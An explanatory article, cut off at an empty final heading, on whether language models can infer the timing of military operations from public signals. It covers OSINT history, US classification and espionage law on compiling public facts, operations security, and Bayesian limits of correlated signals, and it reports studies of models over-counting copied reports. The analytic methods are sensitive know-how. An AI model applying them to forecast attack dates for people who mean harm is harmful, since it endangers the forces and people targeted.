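# Can language models infer imminent military operations from public signals?

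## What does it mean to infer an operation from public signals?

Armed forces leave public traces when they prepare to act. Ships and aircraft broadcast their positions, companies sell satellite photographs of bases, embassies tell their citizens to leave, and bystanders post what they see. Inferring a military operation from public signals means using such traces to work out something a government has kept secret, such as that an attack is coming or the day it will begin. Intelligence services, journalists and hobbyists have long done this. The subject has become more important because language models, the software behind chat assistants, can search and sort this material for anyone who asks.

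The best-known story about the practice is that of Berthold Jacob, a German journalist and pacifist. In the usual telling, Jacob worked out the structure of Hitler's new army, including its commanders' names, by reading German newspapers. The Gestapo, the Nazi secret police, then kidnapped him to find out who had leaked the secrets, and learned that the press had printed all of them. Much of this is accurate. According to the German Resistance Memorial Center's short biography, *Berthold Jacob*, he revealed the German army's secret rearmament in the 1920s, spent nine months in a fortress for it, and left in 1932 to run a press service in Strasbourg. In March 1935 a Gestapo informer lured him to Basel, where agents seized him and took him to Germany. The Nazis accused him of exposing military secrets from exile, according to the Jewish Telegraphic Agency's *Nazis Return Jacob Kidnaped Writer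 to Swiss*, and returned him only after Switzerland threatened to go to the World Court. Nazi agents kidnapped him again in Lisbon during the war, and he died in Berlin in 1944 as a result of his imprisonment.

The part about the newspapers is less certain. The book that fits the story, Jacob's *Das neue deutsche Heer und seine Führer* (1936) ("The new German army and its leaders"), lists the army's officers by rank as of mid-August 1936. It came out more than a year after the Basel kidnapping and so cannot have provoked it. Jacob may also have had human sources. Exiles in Paris feared that the Gestapo had copied the names of his correspondents from his notebook, according to the Jewish Telegraphic Agency's *Believe Nazis Shot Jewish Writer*. It is unclear how much he deduced and how much people told him.

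A case from the American Civil War is better documented. *The long history of OSINT* (Block, 2023) cites the memoirs of the Confederate general Edward Porter Alexander. The Confederates had agents in Washington whose main job was to supply them with Northern newspapers. For a time the Confederates also kept their own count of the troops arriving in the city, but they found it less reliable than the daily papers, which printed each arrival and the brigade or division that received it. By tabulating these reports, Alexander wrote, "we always knew quite accurately the strength of the enemy's army." The historian Michael Fuhlhage, whose work Block summarises, sampled 18 newspapers from the second half of December 1860, before the war began, and found 3,079 items about secession. He judged 1,423 of them potentially useful to an intelligence officer. Most of those were political, and the next largest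 group covered the strength, organisation and movement of troops.

Alexander's table was valuable even though no single line in it was secret. This is called the mosaic problem, where harmless pieces of information can reveal something sensitive when combined. Governments address it with a rule called classification by compilation, which lets them classify a collection of individually unclassified items.

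### From the existence of a force to the hour of its use

Alexander learned which forces existed and how they fitted together. An observer might also want to know where the forces are, whether a government will use them, when, and against what. These questions require quite different evidence. The make-up of an army changes slowly, so a reader of Jacob's 1936 list could have relied on most of it for months. A camera can record a ship's location, but that information goes out of date within hours. Whether a government will attack depends on a decision that a few people may not yet have made. A government moves its ships in much the same way whether it means to strike or to frighten an opponent into concessions. The range and type of the forces rule out some targets but usually leave many.

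Timing is the most sensitive of these. A country that knows an attack is possible will already have taken the precautions it can keep up for months. If it learns which night the attack will come, it can also take measures it could not sustain, such as scattering its aircraft, moving its leaders, putting every air defence crew on alert, or striking first. The attacking crews then face prepared defences.

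Information about timing also goes out of date fastest. A correct date is no use as a warning once the operation starts, and it becomes wrong if the commander postpones. In 1944 German commanders expected an Allied landing in western Europe, but General Eisenhower postponed it from 5 June to 6 June because of the weather, so even a stolen copy of the plan would have given the wrong date. Bellingcat, a civil society group that investigates from open sources, identified Russian military intelligence officers involved in the 2018 poisoning of Sergei and Yulia Skripal in Salisbury. *The rise of open-source intelligence* (Van Puyvelde and Tabárez Rienzi, 2025) cites this work as evidence that outsiders can penetrate state secrets. But the investigators did it after the attack, on facts that would stay true however long they took.

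Intelligence analysts distinguish strategic warning, which is knowing that an attack is likely in a coming period, from tactical warning, which is knowing its time and place. Suppose an observer is 90 percent sure that an attack will come within thirty days but has no reason to prefer one day to another. The probability of an attack tomorrow is then only 3 percent. To predict the day, the observer needs evidence that changes shortly before the attack. A fleet that has been in position for three weeks doesn't provide this, because it looks the same on the last day as on the tenth.

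### Inferences and their look-alikes

To infer an operation from public signals is to reach a conclusion about it from public observations, by steps that another person could repeat with the same material. Alexander's table meets this definition. A correct prediction of an attack does not by itself show that anyone inferred it.

A leak differs from an inference because it depends on someone with access to the secret giving it away. The boundary is blurred, since leaks often surface as public signals. A sailor posts about cancelled leave, an official drops a hint to a reporter, or somebody who knows the plan places a bet. Someone who notices these signals has done nothing improper, but their conclusion still rests on a breach. The same problem affects definitions of open-source intelligence (OSINT), which is intelligence produced from information that anyone may lawfully obtain, free or paid.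 Van Puyvelde and Tabárez Rienzi point out that practitioners often use "grey" data, which is available online although nobody authorised its release, and that a strict legal test would exclude some of it. The distinction between leaks and inference matters to a military trying to keep a secret, because discipline can stop a sailor from posting but cannot hide a fleet crossing an ocean. Preventing leaks and hiding visible movements both fall under operations security (OPSEC), the practice of finding and controlling the observable traces that give away one's own plans.

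A lucky guess is hard to recognize from a single case. If a hundred people each pick a different one of the next hundred nights, and the attack comes on one of those nights, one of them will be right by chance, and people will remember that prediction. Distinguishing luck from inference requires a complete record of predictions, including the misses.

A forecast may also merely repeat the press. When newspapers already report that officials expect a strike within days, someone who puts the chance at 70 percent may be right but has added nothing. A fair test compares the forecast with what an attentive newspaper reader would have believed that morning. The reports may come from anonymous officials, some of whom want to frighten the other side, so the forecast may only repeat a leak or a bluff. Of the forecasts that look like inference but aren't, this kind matters most for language models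 because news articles make up so much of what they find.

### The public signals

Most of these signals exist for reasons unrelated to intelligence. Ships and aircraft carry transponders, which broadcast their identity and position by radio to help prevent collisions. Amateurs with receivers pick up the broadcasts, and websites publish them. Military crews often switch their transponders off. Aviation authorities issue airspace notices to warn pilots away from closed or dangerous areas, and an exercise or a missile test calls for the same kind of notice as an attack.

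Commercial satellite companies sell images of ports and air bases, but cloud, the satellite's orbit and delivery time limit what buyers can see and when. Embassies issue advisories telling citizens to avoid a country or leave it. A government that expects retaliation for its own operation has a strong motive to issue one, but it would also do so if it feared an attack by someone else. Market prices also carry information, including oil prices and prices on prediction markets, where people trade contracts that pay out if a stated event happens. Social media users post photographs of convoys and reports of jets overhead, but also rumours, old footage with new captions and fabrications.

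Any of these can serve as an indicator, meaning an observable event that is more likely if an operation is coming than if it is not. The strength of an indicator depends on its likelihood ratio, which is the first of those probabilities divided by the second. Many striking events are no more likely, or only slightly more likely, when an operation is coming. For example, a large exercise can reproduce most of what precedes an attack, and a government may stage one for that reason.

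Public information has rarely been scarce. *Sailing the Sea of OSINT in the Information Age* (Mercado, 2004) quotes an American intelligence insider who wrote in the early 1960s that open sources "probably furnish the greater part of all information" behind military intelligence on the Soviet Union. By the end of that decade, another complained that a "tidal wave" of printed paper threatened to swamp the agencies. Van Puyvelde and Tabárez Rienzi still count overload among the field's main difficulties, along with unreliable material and legal and ethical limits. They also distinguish information from intelligence. A photograph of a wrecked tank copied from a Telegram channel is information, and it becomes intelligence once someone has checked where it came from, worked out what it means in the wider war and passed it to a person who needed to know. That takes expertise, analytic skill and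 coordination, which they think most people lack, so they conclude that the abundance of open data has not democratised intelligence. Language models make that conclusion less certain because they offer some of the missing skill to anyone with an account.

### What a language model does with the question

A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict how a text continues, then trained further to answer questions. On its own it is poorly suited to warning, because its training data stop at a certain date and the crisis usually comes later. Search gives it more recent information. Suppose a user asks during a crisis whether one country will strike another before the end of the month. The model generates a search query, and a separate program runs it and adds the results to the text the model is processing. The model then generates another query based on those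 results, perhaps about a detail that two articles report differently, and the cycle repeats until the model produces an answer. The model can use other tools in the same way, for example to run a short program it has written for a calculation, open an image, or query a connected database.

The model can go through reports in a dozen languages in minutes, and do so again every morning, but nothing in this loop gives it access to secrets.

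Unless someone has connected it to tracking data, a language model with ordinary web search mostly retrieves what people have written about ships and aircraft, and seldom the tracks themselves. A confident paragraph about naval movements may therefore be based on last week's news. Ten articles that all rely on one anonymous official can look like ten separate confirmations. The model may also give a fluent account of the evidence that does not reflect how it arrived at its estimate.

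Researchers who test models ask for probability forecasts of events defined precisely enough that anyone can later check whether they happened. A model might give a 20 percent chance that one country's forces will strike another's territory before a given date. A statement like "tensions are rising" can't be scored. With enough numerical forecasts, researchers can measure calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. If a forecaster gives fifty events a 20 percent chance each, about ten should occur. A single forecast proves little, because even a well-calibrated forecaster should see a strike follow a 20 percent forecast one time in five.

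Useful warning requires more than good calibration. If strikes begin in a region in two weeks out of every hundred, a forecaster who says 2 percent every Monday is perfectly calibrated but never warns anyone. A useful forecaster must also raise the probability before the weeks with strikes, keep it low in the others, and have reasons for doing so beyond the morning's news.

### Three separate questions

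Arguments about language models and military secrets tend to merge three questions that can have different answers. The first is whether anyone could make the inference by any method. That depends on the operation and on how disciplined the people preparing it are. If the public traces don't contain the date, more computing power won't recover it.

Another question is how much more, if anything, a person achieves with a model than with other available tools. This gain is usually called uplift. Alexander managed with newspapers and a table. A model might save a beginner weeks of learning but give nothing to a state intelligence service that has satellites and spies, so any claim about uplift has to specify who is using the model.

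Whether an assistant should help is a separate question that the other two answers do not settle. The same request can come from a family deciding whether to leave a city, a shipping company with a crew at sea, a reporter, or someone who wants to alert the target. Incorrect answers can also do harm, because a government that believes a false warning may decide to strike first.

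## When do unclassified facts add up to a secret?

Under American law, officials who combine unclassified facts can classify the result, but the classification rules don't apply when a member of the public combines the same facts. To prevent or respond to that, the government has to rely on espionage law or court orders, or keep the facts from becoming public in the first place.

### The rule on compilations

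The Obama administration's *Executive Order 13526* (2009) governs most classified information in the United States. An official with classification authority may classify information only if it concerns one of the listed subjects, such as "military plans, weapons systems, or operations", and the official can identify or describe the damage that disclosure could reasonably be expected to cause. Under Section 1.7(e), a compilation of individually unclassified items may be classified if it reveals an additional association or relationship that meets the order's standards for classification and is not already revealed by the individual items.

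Suppose an unclassified port schedule shows that a pier must be clear on a certain night, and an unclassified supply order shows a brigade drawing cold-weather clothing. Neither document connects the brigade with the pier, but a staff officer's memo that connects them reveals a sailing date. If disclosing that date would damage national security, an official may classify the memo while both source documents stay unclassified.

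The wording predates Executive Order 13526. The Clinton administration's 1995 order had almost the same sentence, and so did the Bush administration's Executive Order 13292, which the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) quotes in an account of the Navy telling its classifiers to pay more attention to compilations. Executive Order 13526 still governed classification in September 2026, when Lauren Harper urged Congress to write the rules into statute instead, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *It's Past Time to Fix Overclassification. Here's Where to Start*.

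The Department of Defense's *Original Classification Authority and Writing a Security Classification Guide* (2025) replaced an older manual's guidance on this subject in January 2025 and was still on the department's list of current manuals in July 2026. Under its narrower rule, officials should not classify a compilation merely because it gathers a lot of information in one place, unless they can explain the damage. The whole must be "greater than the sum of the parts", meaning that the combination reveals something new. The rule also covers material that is already classified, since several items at a lower level can together justify a higher one.

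The manual requires officials to record their decisions about compilations in a classification guide, which tells others what to mark and at what level. Most people who mark documents only follow such guides, and a guide can cover only the combinations its writer thought of. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute, agencies reported 58,501 original classification decisions in 2017, the last year with government-wide figures, and 49 million derivative ones, which carry over a marking from a guide or an existing document.

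The Department of Defense's manual lists readiness dates and dates of operational employment among the details of operations that officials should consider classifying. It also notes that an operation may need more secrecy at the beginning than later. An appendix of questions for classifiers includes whether a capability is "susceptible to data aggregation from artificial intelligence" and whether public information raises a classification problem once someone associates it with the project. The manual does not explain how an official should answer either question.

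Specialists have long found the compilation rule awkward. *Classification of Compilations of Information*, a chapter that began as a 1992 article in a journal for classification managers, starts from the principle that classification is costly and so should cover only information that can be kept from an adversary. A compilation of unclassified items seems to fail that test, because an adversary who can get each item can also combine them. One answer is that officials should have classified at least one of the items in the first place. That works for the brigade and the pier, where the supply order could have been secret, but not for cases where anyone can see the revealing items.

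### Why the rule doesn't reach the public

Section 1.1 of the order allows officials to classify only information that the US government owns, controls or produces, or that someone else produces for it. A hobbyist's spreadsheet of ship sightings fits none of these descriptions. It could match a Secret document line for line and still not be classified, and the hobbyist could post it without breaking any classification rule. The government does not have to declassify its own document just because the same information has appeared elsewhere, so a date can stay classified even when it is a common guess online.

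An executive order is an instruction from the president to the executive branch, so it binds private people mainly through agreements, such as the ones that employees and contractors sign before they see classified material. If a defence contractor's analyst compiles ship sightings under a government contract, the compilation is produced for the government, and section 1.7(e) can apply to it.

Nuclear weapons are the main exception. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 defines certain data about their design as restricted no matter who produces them, and lawyers call such data "born secret". Congress has passed no similar law for the movements of ships and troops.

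### The mosaic argument in court

Courts faced the mosaic problem when people sued the government for information or the government sued to stop former employees from publishing. In *United States v. Marchetti* (1972), the CIA wanted to review the writings of Victor Marchetti, a former officer who had signed a secrecy agreement. A federal appeals court enforced the agreement for classified information that the government had not already made public. It declined to reconsider whether particular items should be classified, reasoning that a fact that looks trivial to an outsider may matter greatly to someone who knows the wider context.

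The mosaic metaphor became prominent through *Halkin v. Helms* (1978). Opponents of the Vietnam War alleged that the National Security Agency (NSA) had intercepted their communications, and the agency refused to confirm or deny it. The court accepted the refusal, writing that modern intelligence resembled the construction of a mosaic, in which analysts fit together "thousands of bits and pieces of seemingly innocuous information". A list of whose messages the agency had and had not acquired could show a foreign intelligence service which channels the agency was monitoring.

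The Supreme Court endorsed this reasoning in *CIA v. Sims* (1985). Two requesters had used the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), which gives the public a right to federal records, to ask who had carried out MKULTRA, the CIA's research programme on controlling human behaviour. The Court let the agency withhold the researchers' names as intelligence sources. It also let the agency withhold the names of some universities and other institutions, because a knowledgeable reader could use them to identify the researchers.

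These decisions go further than the rule on compilations in Section 1.7(e), which covers a collection that already exists and requires the official to identify the association it reveals. Under the mosaic argument, an agency may withhold a single harmless item because an adversary might hold other items that combine with it, and the agency need not show that anyone has them.

The best-known criticism centres on that difference. David Pozen, then a law student, traced the argument's history in *The Mosaic Theory, National Security, and the Freedom of Information Act* (2005). Pozen accepted that adversaries assemble mosaics and called the theory essentially valid. But after the attacks of 11 September 2001, agencies had begun to use it more aggressively and in a form that nobody could falsify. Almost any record might be the missing piece for an unknown reader who holds an unknown set of other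 records. A judge can't disprove that, so the argument can justify withholding almost anything.

Pozen's main example was *Center for National Security Studies v. Department of Justice* (2003), in which a divided appeals court let the government withhold the names of people it had detained after the September 11 attacks. The majority accepted that a complete list might help al-Qaeda map the investigation. In *Detroit Free Press v. Ashcroft* (2002), another appeals court rejected a similar argument for closing a whole category of deportation hearings. The judges accepted that the risk might exist, but thought that such speculation could be used to close any hearing.

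Defenders of deference reply that judges are badly placed to weigh such claims. An intelligence agency knows what its adversaries are looking for and much of what they already have, while a judge sees one document and an affidavit. A court can also order the release of a withheld record later, but it cannot recall a released one. This is a good reason to listen to the agency, but a weaker reason to accept whatever it asserts. The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Exemption 1* explains that FOIA's first exemption covers records that an executive order authorises officials to keep secret and that are "in fact properly classified". Congress amended the act in 1974 so that judges could examine the records themselves. Pozen asked for closer scrutiny. An agency with a real concern could often satisfy it with a sealed filing that names the secret at risk and explains how the record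 helps reveal it.

Artificial intelligence gives agencies a new version of the argument. Simmons, a statistician at US Immigration and Customs Enforcement, argues in the thesis *Leaving the FOIA Window Open* that Congress designed FOIA for paper, and that AI can now combine bulk releases into sensitive information that no agency meant to disclose. Agencies generally may not consider who is asking for a record or why, so it is hard for them to notice someone collecting pieces. Adam Klein, a former chair of the US Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, has raised a related concern about models and redacted documents. The danger is plausible, but it also makes Pozen's objection more pressing. If a model can combine any record with any other, every record becomes slightly more dangerous, which doesn't help an official choose which ones to withhold.

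The Pentagon has asked for a power that would often make the mosaic argument unnecessary. Its draft legislation of June 2026, *Treatment under Freedom of Information Act of certain national security information*, would let the defence secretary withhold some unclassified records if disclosing them would reveal vulnerabilities in defence operations or programmes and the public interest did not outweigh the harm. The draft does not mention compilations. EPIC (2026), a privacy organisation, joined a coalition of transparency and press freedom groups in urging Congress to reject it.

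### Outsiders who combine public facts

None of these disputes settles whether the government can punish or silence a person who owes it no secrecy and uses only public material. The most quoted remark on the subject comes from *Near v. Minnesota* (1931), which did not involve military information. The Supreme Court struck down a state law that a court had used to shut down a Minneapolis scandal sheet, holding that it was a prior restraint, an order that forbids publication in advance. Chief Justice Hughes allowed for exceptions, and wrote that nobody would question a government's power to prevent publication of "the sailing dates of transports or the number and location of troops".

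That is very close to the information at issue here. But the remark was not necessary to the decision, and Hughes was discussing a nation at war. His remark also leaves open whether the exception covers a date that someone has inferred, perhaps wrongly, from what anyone at the harbour could see. Justice Brennan read the exception narrowly in 1971, when the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers. He thought the government had to prove that publication would inevitably, directly and immediately cause something like danger to a transport already at sea. The government would have difficulty proving that about a forecast that gives a strike a 40 percent chance this week.

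Criminal liability can depend on a person's state of mind as well as on the information. In *Gorin v. United States* (1941), a Soviet agent in Los Angeles had paid an employee of naval intelligence for the contents of its reports on Japanese activity. The Supreme Court upheld the convictions under the Espionage Act of 1917 and gave "national defense" a broad meaning. It held that the law was not too vague because it required intent or reason to believe that the information would injure the United States or help a foreign nation. The Court added that there would in all likelihood be no such intent where the government itself had published a report.

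*United States v. Heine* (1945) is the closest precedent for open-source work. Edmund Heine, a former car executive, agreed to send Germany reports on the American aviation industry. He compiled them from newspapers, magazines, technical catalogues, letters to manufacturers and conversations with people in the industry. A jury convicted him of espionage, but the appeals court reversed the conviction because, Judge Learned Hand wrote, all the information was lawfully accessible to anyone willing to "take the pains to find, sift and collate it". The armed services had not tried to keep it secret, and Hand did not think the statute forbade sending abroad what anyone could lawfully spread at home. Heine's conviction for failing to register as a foreign agent stood.

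Heine, who knowingly combined public facts for a hostile power, was therefore not guilty of espionage. But the decision binds only the courts of one region, and Heine acted before the United States entered the war. A separate wartime provision of the espionage law punishes anyone who collects or publishes information about the movement of forces, or about the plans or even "supposed plans" of a military operation, intending it to reach the enemy. Its text does not require the information to be secret. Someone who worked out an operation's date from public tracks in order to warn the target could be convicted unless a court read Hand's limit into this provision or decided that an undeclared conflict was not a "time of war".

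The government came closest to stopping a compilation in *United States v. The Progressive* (1979). Howard Morland, a journalist, had written an article explaining how a hydrogen bomb works, and said he had pieced it together from published sources, interviews and visits to weapons plants. The government sued under the Atomic Energy Act, arguing that an account that brought the ideas together for the first time was dangerous even if each idea was already public. Judge Robert Warren blocked publication, and compared publishing the article to publishing troop movements in wartime. Six months later a newspaper in Madison printed a letter with much of the same material. The government dropped the case before an appeals court could rule, and *The Progressive* ran the article.

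Warren's order shows that at least one judge was willing to stop someone from publishing a compilation of public information when the feared harm was grave enough. It is a weak precedent for military operations, because it rested on a statute that covers privately produced nuclear data and no appeals court reviewed the order. The order also failed to keep the secret, since other people could piece it together as Morland had. The government can also apply pressure outside the courts, as it did in 2026 when it sanctioned a firm that had published images of US forces.

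### When the compiler is a model

No American court has decided how these rules apply when software combines the facts. Heine's case would be a natural starting point, since a model with ordinary web search also works from material that anyone may lawfully read. But Hand assumed a person willing to do painstaking work. The effort required limited how many people would do that work and how many subjects they would cover, and a model removes much of that limit.

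Courts have sometimes treated the effort of gathering public information as important in itself. In *Department of Justice v. Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press* (1989), journalists asked the FBI for a man's criminal record, every entry of which might already have been public in some courthouse. The Supreme Court let the FBI refuse because it saw a vast difference between records scattered across the country that only a diligent search would find and a computerised summary in one place. The case concerned privacy and whether an agency must hand over its own file, but a government lawyer could use the same reasoning to argue that a model's summary of ship movements is a new thing, even though every source is public. The other side would answer that Heine's reports were also convenient summaries.

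The Espionage Act's state-of-mind requirement is harder to apply to language models. The Act requires intent or reason to believe that the information will be used to harm the United States or help a foreign nation, and prosecutors cannot charge a model. A user with that intent may lack the skill to make the inference and get it from the model, without the company that runs the model knowing about that user. People who run search engines and libraries know that some readers mean harm, and courts have not treated that general knowledge as espionage. A company's legal position might change if it learned that a particular customer was working for an enemy and kept serving them.

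A prior restraint is also harder to apply to an assistant's answers than to Morland's manuscript, which a judge could read before ruling. An assistant composes each answer on request and shows it to one person, so a court could only forbid a class of answers in advance. Such an order would look more like regulating a product than stopping a publication. It is also unclear whether constitutional protection for speech covers these answers. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a suit over a teenager's death, a federal judge in Florida declined to hold at an early stage that a chatbot's output was speech.

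If a government official asks a model to summarise unclassified files, the summary is government information and section 1.7(e) can apply. But the model may combine facts in a way that no classification guide foresaw, and the official may have no authority to classify the result. Under the Obama administration's order, an employee or contractor who produces something that seems to need classification must protect it and send it to the responsible agency. The agency then has 30 days to decide, and a planned strike may be over by then.

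### Purple Dragon and the origin of operations security

People can see a force carrying out a plan even when the plan itself is classified. The US military began studying this problem systematically during the Vietnam War. B-52 bombers flying from Guam kept striking places that the enemy had recently left, and commanders suspected spies or broken codes. In late 1966, Admiral Ulysses S. Grant Sharp, who commanded US forces in the Pacific, approved a study code-named Purple Dragon.

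The team followed missions from planning to completion and asked at each stage what an opponent could have observed. Much of the warning came from routine. The bombers crossed airspace that civil airliners used, so the Air Force had to reserve their routes with air traffic controllers in the region, and notices with times and places went out hours before the bombs fell. Crews and support units repeated the same procedures from one raid to the next. Classification could not hide the take-offs, which a Soviet trawler off Guam could watch.

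Some of the traces were visible only to an opponent with radio intercept stations or agents in South Vietnamese offices, so Purple Dragon is an imperfect example of inference from public signals. But it does show a military giving away the timing of secret raids through many small, mostly unclassified acts, each done for a sensible reason.

The team named its method operations security, and the Reagan administration made it a national programme in 1988. Planners first decide which facts an adversary most needs, such as the time of an attack. They then ask who might be looking for those facts and which observable actions would reveal them. After judging how serious each weakness is, they choose countermeasures, such as varying a routine or delaying a notice. Unlike classifiers, who start with a document and decide whether to mark it, they start with what the adversary wants to know and look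 for anything that might reveal it, whether or not it is written down.

### What the auditors found in 2025

*Information Environment* (2025), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examines how well the Pentagon handles this problem. Between May 2024 and October 2025, GAO reviewed policies and interviewed officials in five offices under the defence secretary and in ten of the department's components: the five military services, Cyber Command, Special Operations Command, the NSA, the Defense Intelligence Agency, and the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency. GAO chose the ten components deliberately, so the results do not generalise to the rest of the department. Its investigators also searched the web, including the parts where criminals sell stolen data.

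The auditors used their findings to write four hypothetical scenarios, including one about an aircraft carrier. In it, a news article announces the ship's deployment, and a Navy press release confirms its port visits. Ship-tracking websites and online forums give its positions, and sailors' relatives post photographs and messages in support groups. The auditors wrote that an adversary could combine this information to predict the ship's route and then attack it with drones or sabotage it in port. Pentagon officials who reviewed the scenarios called them realistic and plausible.

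The investigators found real examples of these pieces, but they did not report projecting a past voyage's route from what was public at the time and measuring the error. The scenario also concerns the route of a ship whose deployment the Navy had announced, not the timing of an attack. The audit mentions one case nearer to the timing of an attack, a 2011 Defense Intelligence Agency report on a military enthusiast whose social media posts about movements and locations revealed details of US air operations in Libya.

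The findings about the Pentagon's own practices rest on firmer evidence, because the auditors could check documents against requirements. Training materials in nine of the ten components did not consistently cover the risks of public digital information across all the relevant security areas. Eight of the ten had not assessed threats in all four required areas: force protection, insider threats, mission assurance and OPSEC. Most had concentrated on OPSEC alone, yet GAO told five of the eight, including the Navy, to complete OPSEC assessments as well. Kirschbaum (2025) told a Senate subcommittee in *Information Environment* that 80 percent of the relevant training also dealt mainly with OPSEC.

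Because of this narrowness, a press officer who announces a port visit and a relative who posts a photograph from the quay may each follow the rules of their own area, while nobody is responsible for looking at the two together. The auditors made that point about the Pentagon's public affairs office, which is often the first to see what is about to be released. Its policy on official social media does not mention the office that oversees OPSEC.

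The audit discusses artificial intelligence only briefly. GAO lists it, along with machine learning and data mining, among the technologies that could advance the aggregation of data about people's lives, and says they improve speed, accuracy and the ability to predict behaviour across large data sets. The auditors did not test any model or compare what an adversary could do with and without one. Their 12 recommendations cover policy, training, assessments and cooperation between offices. The Pentagon agreed with 11 and partly agreed with the other, and all 12 were still open in May 2026.

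## How much can several weak signals say about a date?

Weak signals can add up to a strong warning, but only if they are largely independent of one another and bear on the date itself. Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability when new evidence arrives, shows how much each condition matters. In 1972 the CIA analyst Jack Zlotnick, in *Bayes' Theorem for Intelligence Analysis*, described the agency's experiments with the version that uses odds, meaning the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't:

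revised odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds the observer gave the event before seeing the signal. Ideally they start from a base rate, which is how often such an event happens in comparable situations. Zlotnick's example of a signal was a country deploying troops to a border. If an analyst thinks the deployment is twice as likely when war is imminent as when it isn't, the likelihood ratio is 2 and the odds of war double.

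In an invented example, an observer gives a 40 percent chance that one country will strike another within 30 days, and has no reason to prefer any particular day. The chance of a strike in the next 48 hours is then two thirtieths of 40 percent, or about 2.7 percent, which is odds of 1 to 36.5. Then a signal appears that is ten times as likely if a strike will come in those 48 hours as if it won't. The odds become 10 to 36.5, a probability of about 22 percent. A second signal of the same strength, independent of the first, raises the odds to 100 to 36.5, or about 73 percent, so the two signals together make a strike within 48 hours more likely than not, though neither would alone.

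Most real signals are much weaker. Schweitzer's *Bayesian Analysis for Intelligence* describes a CIA project that, from 1974 to 1976, used the rule to estimate the chance of Arab-Israeli hostilities within 30 days. In one illustration, an analyst starts with a 10 percent probability that Israel is planning an offensive against Syria. Israel's finance minister then says that the country's economic situation is one of war and scarcity. The analyst thinks such a remark is 99 percent likely if Israel is planning the offensive and 80 percent likely if it is not. The likelihood ratio is about 1.24, so the probability rises from 10 to 12 percent. Raising it from 10 percent to above 50 percent would take eleven independent items of that strength.

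### The month and the day

Suppose a fleet's arrival is ten times as likely if a strike will come within 30 days as if none will, but equally likely whichever day the strike falls on. The arrival then raises the 30-day probability of a strike from 40 to 87 percent, but the probability for the next 48 hours only from 2.7 to 5.8 percent. A long build-up therefore gives good strategic warning but little tactical warning.

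Waiting does not help much with the date either. If the observer starts from the original 40 percent and 20 days pass with no strike and no new evidence, the chance of a strike in the next 48 hours is only 3.6 percent.

Grabo, a warning analyst for the US Department of Defense for 30 years, wrote in *Warning Intelligence* that the timing of an attack is one of the hardest things to predict. The most visible preparations, the large movements of combat units, may finish well before the supplies are in place, although people expect the clearest evidence in the final hours. An analyst who relies on these movements will tend to warn too early.

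Zlotnick described a related problem near the climax of a crisis. Suppose a large country threatens a small neighbour for weeks and then moves troops to the border. The threats have already ruled out the possibility that it means no harm, which leaves either invasion or extreme pressure short of invasion. A government would move its troops in either case, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1. The move therefore hardly changes the odds of invasion, even though it looks like strong evidence in hindsight.

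Evidence also loses value with age, because governments change their minds. Schweitzer's project asked about a 30-day period that kept moving forward, so a report that analysts had rated in January became less and less relevant. The team dropped old ratings and recalculated from a fixed span of recent evidence. A language model that retrieves a three-week-old article about an imminent attack also has to adjust for the article's age.

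### One deployment, many signals

The 73 percent in the worked example depends on the two signals being independent. An observer can check this by calculating the second signal's likelihood ratio given the first. Suppose the first signal is an unusual number of flights by aerial refueling tankers, and the second is a newspaper story about those flights. Once the flights have happened, the story is about as likely to appear whether or not a strike follows, so its likelihood ratio is about 1 and the probability stays at about 22 percent.

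Signals in a military crisis usually depend on one another. A government sends a squadron overseas, and tankers fly out to refuel it on the way. Hobbyists who track aircraft post about the tankers. Reporters write stories based on the posts, and other outlets rewrite the stories. Traders read them and buy oil, and then another story reports that the oil price has jumped on fears of war. The deployment has now produced six signals, and all of them could have appeared if the squadron had been going to an exercise.

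Many signals are only partly dependent on one another. If *k* signals are equally reliable and the correlation between their errors is *ρ*, they provide as much information as *k* / [1 + (*k* − 1)*ρ*] independent signals. This formula is exact when the errors follow a normal distribution and a rough guide otherwise. With a correlation of 0.3, the eleven items in the CIA illustration are worth fewer than three independent ones. They raise the probability of an offensive from 10 percent to about 17 percent, whereas eleven independent items would raise it to 54 percent. Adding more items of the same kind barely helps, because at that correlation even an unlimited number is worth only 3.3 independent ones.

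*Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (Bara, 2026) cites experiments by the economists Benjamin Enke and Florian Zimmermann in which people systematically counted information from a common source twice. Grabo called this error "false confirmation" when it occurred in intelligence work, and considered it a constant hazard in a crisis. Schweitzer's team addressed it by having an analyst who thought two items overlapped rate only one of them.

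Some language models handle dependence between reports well when the prompt describes it. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, gave four models nearly 3,000 invented puzzles in which two sources each made three reports about a yes-or-no fact. The prompt stated how reliable the reports were and how strongly reports from the same source depended on one another, so each puzzle had an exact answer. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol matched it almost perfectly. Claude Haiku 5.5, with reasoning switched off, treated three reports that were effectively copies as 2.9 independent ones. GPT-6 Luna gave the evidence too little weight overall. Telling the models to count each source only once helped Haiku with the copies, but it made Opus and Sol less accurate when the reports were independent.

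During a crisis, analysts aren't told how correlated the reports are, and Bara proved that in general no method can recover the correlations from the reports alone. Nearly identical reports may come from independent observers, and reports that look quite different may all derive from a single earlier one. Bara also had a language model produce reports from synthetic documents and combined them with a formula that assumed independence. The formula's stated range contained the true value 94 percent of the time with one report, but only 26 percent of the time with 32 reports drawn from the same underlying evidence.

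Such copies are common in news coverage. In *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026) ran a copy detector over 200,000 English news articles from 2017 to 2019 and linked 18.9 percent of them to a near-copy from another outlet. This is a minimum, partly because the detector found none of the articles that language models had reworded. The researchers then showed four older models false claims about invented people. Llama 3.2, a small model, accepted 6 percent of the claims when given one report and 71 percent when given three identical ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the strongest of the four, accepted none when a note explained that the three identical reports were reprints of one wire story. When the three reports were worded differently, it accepted every claim without a note and 36 percent with a note that they were rewrites of one story.

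Together, these results suggest that strong models mostly need better information about where reports come from. A model with web search can sometimes find this, for instance by following a story back to the post it cites, but it can't trace a story that cites only "officials". Asking several assistants doesn't solve the problem. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that agents that share a model family, a body of documents or a tool may provide much less independent information than their number suggests.

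### Missed attacks and false alarms

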